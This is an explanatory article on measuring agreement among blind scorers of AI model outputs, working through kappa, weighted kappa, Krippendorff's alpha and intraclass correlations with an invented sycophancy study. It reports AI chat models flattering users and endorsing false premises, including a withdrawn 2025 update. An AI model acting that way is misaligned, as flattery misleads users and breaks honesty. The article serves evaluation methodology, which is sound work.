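# Agreement among blind scorers of model outputs, and how few scorers can support a reliable effect estimate

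## What does it mean to have model outputs scored blind by several people?

Blind scoring by a panel is a way to measure how an AI model behaves when no answer key exists. Several people (*scorers*) read the same texts from a model (*outputs*) and give each one a number according to written rules (the *rubric*). They do not know which model, or which version of a model, wrote each output. Researchers then average the numbers and compare the averages. Medicine and psychology relied on panels like this long before language models existed, and most of the statistical methods come from those fields.

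Kara and Işık (2026), in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions*, followed the usual procedure. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 30 questions that patients ask after lumbar fusion, an operation on the lower spine. Kara removed everything that identified the source from the 90 replies, shuffled them and gave them the same layout. Three other neurosurgeons, each working alone, scored every reply from 1 to 4 for accuracy and for four aspects of quality. Kara took no part in the scoring and withheld the key linking replies to models until the scoring was finished.

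Panels this small are normal. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) had two people check the scores that an AI judge (a language model used as a scorer) had given to replies from four chatbots. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had five people do the same for Google's Gemini models. So a claim about a model with millions of users can depend on how a few people used a four- or five-point scale, and how far the claim can be trusted depends on the kinds of mistake those people make.

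### An invented study

Suppose a company updates its chat model, and some users complain that the new version flatters them. This happened to OpenAI, which withdrew an update in 2025 for flattering users (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026, *The Social Sycophancy Scale*). The technical word for this is *sycophancy*, which Klem and Peters define roughly as a tendency to praise, agree with or validate a user too much, even when the user is wrong.

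Suppose a researcher writes 100 prompts and gives each one to both the updated version of the model (condition A) and the old one (condition B), producing 200 replies. A *condition* is one of the things being compared, and two different system prompts could also be conditions. An assistant who does no scoring removes the labels, shuffles the replies and keeps the key. Three scorers then rate every reply for sycophancy from 1 to 5, which yields 600 scores. If the mean score is 2.9 for A and 2.5 for B, the *effect* is the difference between the two means, 0.4 points.

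The rubric has to define what each score means. On Keough's five-point scale, 1 means that the model refuses appropriately or stays neutral, and 5 means that it enthusiastically endorses a false or harmful premise. The scores in between are harder to assign. Keough describes replies that turn down a request while soothing the user ("I respect your perspective, but..."), and careful scorers might disagree on whether such a reply is a 2 or a 3. Kara and Işık gave their scorers a description of every score. For accuracy, a 2 meant an important error or omission, and a 3 meant only a minor imprecision. Such descriptions leave less room for interpretation, though scorers still have to decide which omissions are important.

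The scorers are *blind* when they do not know which condition produced each reply. This is meant to keep their expectations about the update from affecting the scores, though a reply's wording may still reveal its source. Scorers can also be blind to the hypothesis, meaning that they do not know what the researchers hope to find. Kara and Işık's scorers knew neither the source nor the hypothesis. Keough was one of his own five scorers, and three others were members of his family. He concedes that they were not blind to the hypotheses in the way an independent panel would be, and he treats their scores as a consistency check on his AI judge, not as independent ground truth.

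A study like this has N prompts or outputs, K ratings per output, and R different scorers. The invented study has 100 prompts, K = 3 and R = 3. K equals R because the design is *crossed*, meaning that every scorer rates every output in every condition. Keough's human check was not crossed, because different subsets of its five-person panel scored different replies. The panel produced 236 scores for 73 replies, so R was 5 while K averaged about 3.2.

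Crossing, which means having every scorer read every reply, matters because people use scales differently. If Scorer 2 tends to give high numbers and receives mostly replies from version A, that habit makes A look more sycophantic than it is. If Scorer 2 reads all 200 replies, the habit raises both versions' averages equally.

### What goes into a single score

Measurement theory starts from a simple idea: the number a scorer writes down is partly a fact about the output and partly error. For the invented study the sum has five terms:

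observed score = score the reply deserves + mistake all scorers share + scorer's leniency + scorer's own reading of this reply + scorer's inconsistency

*Leniency* is a scorer's tendency to score everything higher or lower than other scorers do. High leniency means giving higher scores, even when a higher score is less kind, so a scorer with high leniency on a sycophancy scale finds more sycophancy everywhere. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability of multi-observer ordinal data* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) includes a clear medical example of leniency, in which experts sorted 33 recordings of fetal heart rate during labour into normal, suspicious and pathological. Two of the experts chose the same class for 23 recordings. For the other ten, one of the two, Expert 2, always chose the more alarming class, by exactly one step.

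*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* deals with leniency in ratings of attractiveness, where one person may rate every face higher than another does while both put the faces in the same order. Some statistical models give leniency its own term. In *Rating the Raters*, a study of ratings of hateful comments, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) call this term severity, which is leniency with the sign reversed. In their model, the log-odds that a scorer picks the higher of two neighbouring answers equal the hatefulness of the comment, minus the difficulty of the question, minus the scorer's severity, minus a threshold for that step of the scale. A more severe scorer is therefore less likely to pick the higher answer for the same comment.

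A single reply can illustrate the other errors. A user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant and asks the model for feedback. The model praises the plan and quotes a failure rate for new restaurants that is far too low. The reply deserves a 4 under the rubric.

| | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the reply deserves | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mistake all three share | −1 | −1 | −1 |
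| Leniency | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Own reading of this reply | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Inconsistency | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Observed score | 4 | 4 | 1 |

None of the three scorers knows the real failure rate, so they all mistake false reassurance for information and mark the reply one point too low. Scorer 2 also adds a point, as always. Scorer 3 reads the opening compliment as gentle irony, which nobody else does and which affects only this reply. Scorer 1 has just read five blunt replies in a row, so this one seems gushing by contrast and gets a higher score than the 3 Scorer 1 would have given it the next morning. Scorers 1 and 2 both reach the right number by accident, because their errors cancel out.

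The average of 4, 4 and 1 is 3. The individual errors cancel exactly in this example, but in real data they shrink gradually as the average includes more scorers. The shared mistake stays at its full size, and adding ten more scorers who also knew nothing about restaurants would not reduce it.

The design of the study determines which errors the researcher can tell apart. The researcher can detect leniency by comparing each scorer's average over all 200 replies. To separate a scorer's stable but peculiar reading from plain inconsistency, the researcher needs the scorer to score the same reply again some days later, without a reminder of the first score. Vanbelle and colleagues call this an intra-observer study, one in which only the time of the measurement changes. No calculation on the 600 scores can reveal a mistake that all the scorers share, because it produces no disagreement.

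A low score from one person can also be correct. In Kara and Işık's study, one neurosurgeon gave a 2 for patient safety to a Gemini reply about when patients may shower after the operation, while the other two gave it a 3 or a 4. The low scorer may have been harsher, made a mistake, or noticed a risk that the other two overlooked, and readers cannot tell which from the scores alone.

Disagreement between scorers is one of several sources of noise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, also lists prompt wording, randomness in the model's text generation, and the choice of test questions. Even with perfect scorers, another 100 prompts, or a second reply to each of the same 100, would give a somewhat different effect estimate.

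### Agreement, reliability and validity

People often treat these words as interchangeable. Vanbelle and colleagues found this confusion when they reviewed studies of heart-rate readings in labour, and it led some researchers to report a statistic that did not fit their question.

*Agreement* is how close different scorers' scores are for the same output. *Reliability* is how well the scores distinguish between outputs despite scorer error. When it is high, other scorers, or the same ones on another day, would rank the outputs in much the same order. Single-scorer reliability is the share of the variance in one scorer's scores that reflects real differences between outputs. If real differences contribute a variance of 0.8 and the scorer's errors contribute another 0.8, reliability is 0.5. *Validity* is whether the scores measure what they are supposed to measure.

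Two scorers can put replies in the same order, with the same gaps between them, without agreeing on the score of any reply. For example, Scorer 1 might give four replies the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, while Scorer 2 gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Scores can be unreliable even when agreement looks excellent. For example, two people might score ten replies to harmless recipe requests for sycophancy, where every reply deserves a 1. Scorer 1 gives the fourth reply a 2 and the rest a 1; Scorer 2 gives the seventh a 2 and the rest a 1. They agree on eight of the ten replies, but the differences each scorer finds between replies are due to chance and would change if the scoring were repeated. Such scores can't really be valid, because they don't track sycophancy or anything else about the replies.

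Scores can be reliable without being valid. The Stanford chapter gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong. In the invented study, three scorers might all give higher numbers to replies with a warmer tone, whether or not those replies flatter the user. They would agree with each other and reproduce their ranking next month, but they would be measuring warmth instead of sycophancy. Rehani and colleagues had 877 people rate chatbot conversations in three studies and found that sycophancy went together with empathy. One of the three parts of the scale they built is excitement, with items such as whether the chatbot was enthusiastic about the conversation. A scorer without a precise rubric could easily confuse warmth with sycophancy.

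Even careful researchers can use the same word for different behaviours. Klem and Peters point to two published tests of sycophancy. SycEval mainly measures explicit agreement with a user's factual claims, while ELEPHANT measures how far a model protects the user's self-image. The tests ranked the same models in opposite order, with Gemini the most sycophantic on the first and the least on the second. Perfect scorers would not remove that conflict, because the rubrics define sycophancy differently.

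High agreement also does not prove that the steps of a scale work as intended. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate social media comments on a ten-question survey about hate speech. The models agreed well on the question about violence, with an agreement coefficient of 0.758. This statistic compares observed agreement with a baseline, and 1 means perfect agreement. Yet the thresholds between neighbouring answers did not rise in order, so a higher answer did not reliably indicate a stronger judgement.

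Evidence of validity has to come from outside the panel. Rehani and colleagues got such evidence by testing their scale on conversations with chatbots instructed either to flatter the user or to challenge the user's view. The scale distinguished between the two kinds of conversation.

### Three questions a study may ask

How much agreement a panel needs depends on which question the researcher wants to answer. Three questions are common, and the invented study could help answer any of them.

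Deciding what score an individual output deserves requires the most agreement among scorers. If the company wants to inspect every reply that earns a 4 or more, the actual number matters, and a scorer who scores one point too high will send many harmless replies to inspection. All the errors in the table affect each reply's score in full.

The company may want to rank the outputs, perhaps to pick the 20 most sycophantic replies for retraining. If every scorer has read every reply, a lenient scorer does no harm, because adding a point to all 200 replies doesn't change their order. Scorers who read some replies in a peculiar way or score inconsistently can still distort the ranking. The study of faces makes the same distinction. Consistent order is enough to pick the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but choosing those above a fixed cut-off requires agreement on absolute values.

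When the question is whether condition A scores higher than condition B, no single reply matters much. If a scorer misreads the restaurant reply, that scorer's average for A moves by only a hundredth of the error, and misreadings of other replies will often push the other way. Scorers can therefore disagree a good deal about individual replies and still support a sound comparison of the averages. In *The Testing Effect and Far Transfer*, a learning experiment, three people marked a portion of the test answers right or wrong. Their agreement on single answers, corrected for chance, was 0.82 in one group and 0.74 in the other. The paper calls a demand for exact agreement "unnecessarily strict" when the aim is to compare group means. Two scorers' total test scores correlated at 0.97 and 0.93.

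However, a shared mistake cancels out of the comparison only if it affects both versions equally. If the updated model quotes more false statistics than the old one, scorers who cannot spot them will all understate the effect. Scorers can also differ about the effect itself, which is called *scorer-by-condition variation*. Suppose the updated model uses a lot of exclamation marks, which Scorer 1 reads as fawning and Scorer 3 as ordinary friendliness. Scorer 1 then finds a difference of 0.7 points between the versions, Scorer 2 finds 0.4 and Scorer 3 finds 0.1. The average is still 0.4, but it now depends heavily on who is on the panel. Another hundred prompts would make each scorer's figure more precise but would not reduce the real differences between scorers.

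## How is agreement between scorers measured?

Agreement coefficients compare the disagreement in a set of scores with the disagreement expected if the scores were unrelated to the outputs. They differ in how much weight they give each disagreement and in whether they count it as disagreement when one scorer is consistently more lenient than another. The choice of coefficient depends partly on whether the rubric asks for an unordered label (such as the kind of flattery in a reply), a grade on an ordered scale (such as sycophancy from 1 to 5) or a quantity with equal steps (such as the number of false statements).

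### Percent agreement

The simplest measure is the share of outputs that get the same score from both scorers. If two scorers read 100 replies and mark whether each one flatters the user, their agreement is the number of replies they mark the same way, divided by 100.

| | Scorer 2: yes | Scorer 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer 1: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Scorer 1: no | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

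They agree on 40 + 40 = 80 replies, so percent agreement is 80%.

With three scorers, percent agreement can be calculated in more than one way. Suppose three people answer the same yes-or-no question about ten replies. Four replies get three yeses, three get three noes, and three get one yes and two noes. All three scorers agree on seven of the ten replies, or 70%. Agreement can also be counted by pairs of scorers. There are three pairs for each reply, and 24 of the 30 pairs agree, or 80%. Papers do not always say which figure they report.

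A bigger problem is that people can agree by chance. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes a panel that judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of members agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases. Two people tossing coins would agree on 50%. Two people who each called a random 80% of the cases appropriate would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Without knowing how often the panel said "appropriate", readers cannot tell whether its members agreed much more often than they would have by chance.

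On ordered scales, researchers sometimes count two scores within one point of each other as agreement, which makes agreement by chance even more common. If two scorers use only 2, 3 and 4, equally often and at random, their scores will be within one point 78% of the time.

Percent agreement is worth reporting because it is easy to interpret. For example, 80 percent agreement means that a second scorer would have scored one reply in five differently. But percent agreement alone can't show that the scorers were basing their scores on the replies.

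### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 as a way to remove the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement comes from the totals in the table. Each scorer said yes to half of the replies. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the replies and both would say no to another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.50. Then

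kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

The scorers agreed 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They therefore achieved 30 of the 50 percentage points possible above chance, which gives a kappa of 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Kappa's "chance" baseline is the agreement expected if each scorer kept their own rates of yes and no but assigned answers without regard to the replies. The formula does not assume that anyone actually guesses. When almost every reply deserves the same answer, the expected agreement is high, so kappa can be low even though the scorers rarely disagree.

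Cohen's kappa suits two scorers and unordered labels. It is a poor fit for a five-point scale because it counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as heavily as one between 1 and 5.

### Weighted kappa for ordered scales

Cohen's solution, published in 1968, was to give each pair of scores a weight, which is zero for a match and grows with the gap:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed weight / average weight expected by chance)

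Linear weights penalize a disagreement by the gap between the two scores, while quadratic weights use the square of that gap, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

*A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example in which two observers scored the same teacher on 35 items, from 1 (predominantly weak) to 4 (predominantly strong).

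| | Second observer: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First observer: 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 0 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 1 | 6 | 24 | 4 | 35 |

The observers agreed on 27 of 35 items, or 77%. Chance agreement is (1×1 + 5×6 + 18×24 + 11×4) / 35² = 0.41, which gives an unweighted kappa of 0.61.

The scores differed by one step in all eight mismatches, so the average observed weight is 8/35 = 0.23 with either linear or quadratic weights. The average weight expected by chance is 0.72 with linear weights and 1.00 with quadratic weights. Linear kappa is therefore 1 − 0.23/0.72 = 0.68, and quadratic kappa is 1 − 0.23/1.00 = 0.77.

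The same 35 pairs of scores give 0.61, 0.68 or 0.77 depending on the weights, so readers can't interpret a reported "kappa" properly unless the paper names the weights it used. Some methodologists advise against weighted kappa because the weights are arbitrary. Their objection has some merit for a rubric like Keough's, where the step from a neutral reply to a slightly soothing one may not be the same size as the step from mild to enthusiastic endorsement. But unweighted kappa also has weights, since it treats all disagreements as equally bad, which is usually the least plausible assumption for an ordered scale.

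Quadratic weights have the advantage of linking kappa to the variance of the scores. For two scorers,

quadratic kappa = 2 × covariance / (variance₁ + variance₂ + [N/(N − 1)] × (mean₁ − mean₂)²)

The covariance measures how much the two sets of scores rise and fall together. The last term in the denominator accounts for the difference in leniency. It is the squared difference between the first observer's average score, 3.11, and the second's, 2.89, multiplied by a factor close to 1. Without this term, the formula becomes one form of the intraclass correlation, and the result rises from 0.77 to 0.81. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which is also unaffected by differences in how widely the observers spread their scores, is 0.83.

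### Fleiss's kappa for several scorers

In 1971 Joseph Fleiss published a version of kappa for any number of scorers. In his version, observed agreement is the share of pairs of scorers who agree, averaged over the outputs. Chance agreement is the probability that two answers drawn at random from all the answers match.

For the ten replies with three scorers, 24 of the 30 pairs of scores agree, so observed agreement is 0.80. The individual scores are 15 yeses and 15 noes, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and Fleiss's kappa is 0.60.

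Fleiss's kappa pools the answers without tracking who gave which one, so it is suitable when different people score different outputs, as long as each output gets the same number of ratings. In a crossed design, where every scorer scores every output, pooling discards useful information. A researcher can instead calculate Cohen's kappa for every pair of scorers and average the results, which gives Light's kappa. If Scorers 1 and 2 reach 0.75 with each other but only 0.40 with Scorer 3, the researcher has a reason to talk to Scorer 3 that a pooled coefficient would have hidden.

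### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis, in which trained readers sort texts into categories. It starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two scorers, Meg and Owen, each score ten items 0 or 1. They disagree on four items, so observed disagreement is 0.40. Their 20 scores consist of fourteen 0s and six 1s. Two scores drawn at random from those 20, without replacement, differ with probability (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19) = 0.442. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442 = 0.095. It is close to zero because Meg and Owen agree on 60% of the items, barely more than the 56% expected by chance.

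When scores are labels and none are missing, alpha differs from Fleiss's kappa only in drawing without replacement, which corrects for small samples. For the ten replies with three scorers, alpha is 0.61 and kappa is 0.60. With hundreds of scores, the two are practically identical.

Alpha is more useful when scores are missing. In a larger example, four observers sort 12 items into five categories, but seven of the 48 scores are missing. One item has only one score, so there is nothing to compare it with and Krippendorff drops it. That leaves 40 scores. Each remaining item contributes all its pairs of scores, weighted so that the item counts in proportion to how many scores it has. Keough's family panel also produced data with missing scores, which Fleiss's kappa in its usual form cannot handle.

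Alpha also changes with the type of scale. The formula can treat the five categories as:

| Type of scale | Size of a disagreement | Alpha for the same 40 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Labels (nominal) | 1 for any mismatch | 0.743 |
| Ranks (ordinal) | Square of the number of scores lying between the two ranks | 0.815 |
| Equal steps (interval) | Square of the gap | 0.849 |

When the categories are treated as unordered labels, observed disagreement is 0.20 and expected disagreement is 0.78. When they are treated as equally spaced, the figures are 0.43 and 2.87. Alpha is higher in the second case because most mismatches in these data are between neighbouring categories, while scores paired at random would often be far apart.

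For ordinal alpha, Krippendorff measures the distance between two ranks by counting the scores between them, plus half of the scores at each end. The observers used 1 nine times and 2 thirteen times, so the distance from 1 to 2 is (9 + 13)/2 = 11, or 121 when squared. They used 4 and 5 much less often, so the distance between those ranks is 4, or 16 when squared. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, a guide to the software package of that name, instead lists the squared difference between ranks as the ordinal distance, which assumes equal steps. The term "ordinal alpha" can therefore refer to different calculations in different papers.

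### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is for scores that a researcher is willing to treat as quantities. It is based on analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a table of scores into variation between rows, between columns and a remainder. *Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) sets out six forms of the ICC and illustrates them with four scorers who each rated the same six targets.

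| Target | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 | Scorer 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7.50 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4.75 |
| Mean | 7.67 | 2.50 | 4.33 | 6.67 | 5.29 |

Scorer 2 gives much lower scores than Scorer 1, but both rank target 5 highest and put targets 2 and 4 in the lower half. How well they agree depends on whether that difference in level matters.

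Every form of the ICC uses some of the following four numbers, called mean squares. N is 6 and K is 4.

| Mean square | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Between targets (BMS) | K × variance of the target means | 11.24 |
| Within targets (WMS) | Average variance of the scores in a row | 6.26 |
| Between scorers (JMS) | N × variance of the scorer means | 32.49 |
| Residual (EMS) | Variation left after removing target and scorer means | 1.02 |

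**One-way ICC.** This form is for a study in which each target has its own set of scorers. The researcher cannot separate leniency from other errors, so everything that varies within a row counts as error:

ICC(1,1) = (BMS − WMS) / (BMS + (K − 1) × WMS) = 4.98 / 30.02 = 0.17

**Agreement ICC.** Here the design is crossed, and the scorers are a random sample from a larger population of possible scorers. Leniency still counts as error, but the researcher can now estimate it separately:

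ICC(2,1) = (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (K − 1) × EMS + K × (JMS − EMS) / N) = 10.22 / 35.28 = 0.29

**Consistency ICC.** The design is again crossed, but these four scorers are the only ones of interest, and their differences in level do not count:

ICC(3,1) = (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (K − 1) × EMS) = 10.22 / 14.30 = 0.71

The gap between the agreement ICC (0.29) and the consistency ICC (0.71) is due entirely to differences in scorers' leniency. The variances estimated from the mean squares are (11.24 − 1.02)/4 = 2.56 for real differences between targets, (32.49 − 1.02)/6 = 5.24 for leniency, and 1.02 for the remainder. The agreement ICC is 2.56 divided by the sum of all three, while the consistency ICC leaves 5.24 out of that sum. In these data, leniency makes up 59% of the variance in a single score, more than twice as much as the real differences between targets.

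The one-way figure, 0.17, is lower still because its formula assumes that a different panel scored each target. Under that assumption, target 5 might have a high average only because its scorers were lenient, so the formula attributes some of the differences between targets to luck. This is a mistake for a crossed design, and Shrout and Fleiss warn that it makes reliability look worse than it is. If the panels had differed, 0.17 would be the right kind of figure to report.

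Hughes shows that Krippendorff's alpha for a scale with equal steps is close to the one-way ICC. For this table, alpha is 0.15. A researcher who uses alpha for a crossed design therefore counts differences in leniency between scorers as disagreement, perhaps without noticing.

Each scorer rated each target only once, so the residual combines a scorer's own reading of a particular target with plain inconsistency. If all the scorers share a mistake that affects some targets more than others, the formulas count it as a real difference between the targets.

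#### One scorer or the mean of several

Each form also has a version for the average of the K scorers:

ICC(1,K) = (BMS − WMS) / BMS

ICC(2,K) = (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (JMS − EMS) / N)

ICC(3,K) = (BMS − EMS) / BMS

For averaged scores, the results are 0.44, 0.62 and 0.91, which are higher than for single scorers because averaging reduces individual errors. The last formula is the same as Cronbach's alpha, a common statistic for questionnaires that is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha. Shrout and Fleiss add the condition that no scorer is harsher or more lenient on some targets than on others.

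Six forms of the intraclass correlation (ICC), calculated from the same table of 24 scores, range from 0.17 to 0.91, so an ICC is hard to interpret if a paper doesn't name the form. In an example from Shrout and Fleiss, a psychologist named Bayes had 30 observers rate the interpersonal warmth of 15 people and correctly reported a reliability of 0.90 for the average of all 30 ratings. But she then drew conclusions about what single observers perceive, without reporting that the reliability of a single observer was below 0.30.

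#### Does leniency matter?

Shrout and Fleiss paired agreement with random scorers and consistency with fixed ones. In *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*, McGraw and Wong (1996) separated the choice between agreement and consistency from the choice between random and fixed scorers, and introduced the labels ICC(A,1) for agreement and ICC(C,1) for consistency. According to the manual for Stata's *icc* command, the two papers contain ten versions of the ICC but only six different calculations. Treating scorers as random rather than fixed usually changes only the conclusion the coefficient supports, not its value.

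McGraw and Wong illustrate the difference between consistency and agreement with adopted children, whose IQs tend to be higher than their biological mothers' but still correlate with them. In a data set of ten mother-child pairs, the consistency ICC is 0.71 whether the children average 3, 9 or 15 points higher than their mothers, but the agreement ICC falls from 0.72 to 0.62 to 0.49. Similarly, a scorer who is uniformly more lenient than the others lowers the agreement ICC but not the consistency ICC.

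John Bartko argued in 1976 that consistency is never the right standard for scorers. Shrout and Fleiss thought this was too strict, and their argument applies to comparisons between models. If the researcher calculates the difference between conditions for each scorer before averaging, differences in leniency cancel out and the consistency ICC applies. If each scorer rates a different batch of outputs and the researcher combines the scores, those differences stay in the data and the agreement ICC applies.

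Consistency is therefore enough for the invented study. But the consistency ICC does not measure scorer-by-condition variation separately. That variation goes into the residual along with misreadings of single replies, so the ICC can be respectable even when scorer-by-condition variation is present.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Some papers report only a Pearson correlation between two scorers. That correlation is 1 for the earlier pair who scored four replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 4, 5, even though they disagreed on every reply.

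| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |
| Consistency ICC | 1.00 |
| Agreement ICC | 0.77 |
| Percent agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |

If the company inspects every reply with a score of 4 or more, it will inspect one reply using Scorer 1's scores and two using Scorer 2's. The correlation of 1.00 does not reflect this difference, because adding any constant to one scorer's numbers leaves the correlation unchanged.

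Multiplying one scorer's scores by a positive number doesn't change the correlation either. If Scorer 1 gives three replies 2, 3 and 4 and Scorer 2 gives them 1, 3 and 5, the correlation is still 1.00, even though the gaps between Scorer 2's scores are twice as large. The consistency ICC falls to 0.80. Scorer 2 would also tend to find twice the difference between the two models, which affects the effect estimate.

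### Confidence intervals

A coefficient is an estimate, and another sample of outputs would give a different one. For kappa, the usual interval relies on a standard error. In 1969 Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published a formula for it that works for large samples, with or without weights. For the 100 replies with a kappa of 0.60, the standard error is 0.08. A simpler approximation, which treats chance agreement as known, gives the same answer here:

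√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.08

The 95% interval is 0.60 ± 1.96 × 0.08, or 0.44 to 0.76. Four times as many replies would halve its width.

For alpha, Hughes recommends a bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples. The computer picks outputs at random from the data, with replacement, until it has as many as the original study. It keeps all the scores for each output together, recalculates alpha, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the recalculated alphas form the interval. In the invented study, the computer should pick whole prompts, because the two replies to one prompt are not independent.

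Hughes applied this to Krippendorff's 12 items and got an alpha of 0.74, with an interval from 0.46 to 1.00. Without one item, which the four observers scored 1, 2, 3 and 4, alpha would have been 0.86. Hughes also tested a different bootstrap that Krippendorff had recommended and two other packages use. Its intervals were far too narrow. In some of Hughes's simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 74% of the time.

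Confidence intervals for the ICC come from the F distribution, which describes how much the ratio of two mean squares varies by chance. For the consistency ICC in Shrout and Fleiss's table, the ratio BMS/EMS is 11.03. Dividing it by 3.58, a value from an F table, gives 3.08, so the lower limit is (3.08 − 1)/(3.08 + 3) = 0.34. Multiplying 11.03 by another value from the table, 6.43, gives 70.9, so the upper limit is (70.9 − 1)/(70.9 + 3) = 0.95.

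| Form | One scorer (95% interval) | Mean of four (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | 0.17 (−0.13 to 0.72) | 0.44 (−0.88 to 0.91) |
| Agreement | 0.29 (0.02 to 0.76) | 0.62 (0.07 to 0.93) |
| Consistency | 0.71 (0.34 to 0.95) | 0.91 (0.68 to 0.99) |

With only six targets, all these intervals are wide. More targets would quickly narrow the interval for consistency, but would narrow the one for agreement much less. Fleiss and Shrout explain in *Approximate Interval Estimation for a Certain Intraclass Correlation Coefficient* that when the scorers are a random sample, the interval must also account for the mean square between scorers. That mean square depends on only R scorer averages, no matter how many outputs each scorer has read.

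Suppose that in the invented study the real differences between replies have a variance of 0.8, leniency has an estimated variance of 0.2, and the remaining errors have a variance of 0.6. The agreement ICC is then 0.8/1.6 = 0.50. With three scorers, the variance of leniency is estimated from only three values. If leniency is normally distributed, the 95% interval for its variance runs from 0.27 to 39.5 times the estimate, or from 0.05 to 7.9. The agreement ICC could therefore be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.55, even if the scorers read an unlimited number of replies. With ten scorers and the same estimates, the range would be 0.39 to 0.54.

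The consistency ICC in this example is 0.8/1.4 = 0.57. With 200 replies and three scorers, its interval is roughly 0.49 to 0.64. We can therefore estimate fairly precisely how consistently these three people order the replies, but we learn very little about how much leniency varies among people in general.

A bootstrap that resamples only the outputs keeps the same three scorers in every sample, so its confidence interval leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of scorers. Resampling the scorers as well helps little when there are only three, because on average one sample in nine consists of the same person three times.

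Statistical programs often also test whether the agreement coefficient is zero. Rejecting zero shows only that the scorers agree more than chance would predict, which is a very low bar for people who have read the same rubric.

### Which statistic to use

For ordered grades, the choice between quadratic kappa and an ICC often matters little. De Raadt and colleagues compared seven coefficients on simulated and real data and found that quadratic kappa, the consistency ICC and the Pearson correlation differ little when the scorers have similar averages and similar spreads. When the averages differ, the researcher has to decide whether differences in leniency matter for the research question. The table is for studies that need the reliability of a single scorer. If the study uses the panel's average score, the ICC for the mean is the one to report, preferably next to the ICC for a single scorer.

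| Rubric | Scorers | Research question | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Two, crossed | Do they give the same label? | Cohen's kappa, with percent agreement |
| Labels | Three or more, same number per output | Do they give the same label? | Fleiss's kappa, or the average of the pairwise kappas if crossed |
| Ordered grades | Two, crossed | How far apart are their grades? | Weighted kappa, naming the weights |
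| Any of the three types | Two or more, with missing scores | Could one scorer replace another? | Krippendorff's alpha, naming the type of scale |
| Quantities, or grades with roughly equal steps | Different scorers for each output | What score does each output deserve? | One-way ICC |
| Quantities, or grades with roughly equal steps | Two or more, crossed | What score does each output deserve? | Agreement ICC |
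| Quantities, or grades with roughly equal steps | Two or more, crossed | Which outputs score higher than others? | Consistency ICC |
| Quantities, or grades with roughly equal steps | Two or more, crossed | Does one condition score higher than another? | Consistency ICC, with the effect for each scorer |

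## Why can the same agreement give a high coefficient in one study and a low one in another?

An agreement coefficient depends on the outputs as well as on the scorers. The same scorers, working just as carefully, get a high coefficient when the outputs differ widely and a low one when almost all of them deserve the same score. Many of the behaviours that researchers look for in AI models are rare, so a kappa of 0.2 may mean that the scorers were careless or only that the model seldom misbehaved.

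### Rare behaviours

In the earlier example of kappa, two scorers each said that 50 of 100 replies flattered the user. They agreed on 80 replies, and kappa was 0.60. Suppose they now read 100 replies from a model that rarely flatters, and again agree on 80. Both say yes to 5 replies and no to 75, and each says yes to 10 that the other rejects. Each scorer has said yes to 15 replies, so chance agreement is 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745, and

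kappa = (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.22

The scorers could be equally accurate in both cases. Suppose each judges 89% of replies correctly, whether or not the reply flatters, and their mistakes are unrelated. We should expect the first set of results if half of the replies flatter the user, and the second, to the nearest whole reply, if only 5% do. But in the second case most yeses are wrong, because each scorer catches about four of the five flattering replies and wrongly marks ten or eleven others.

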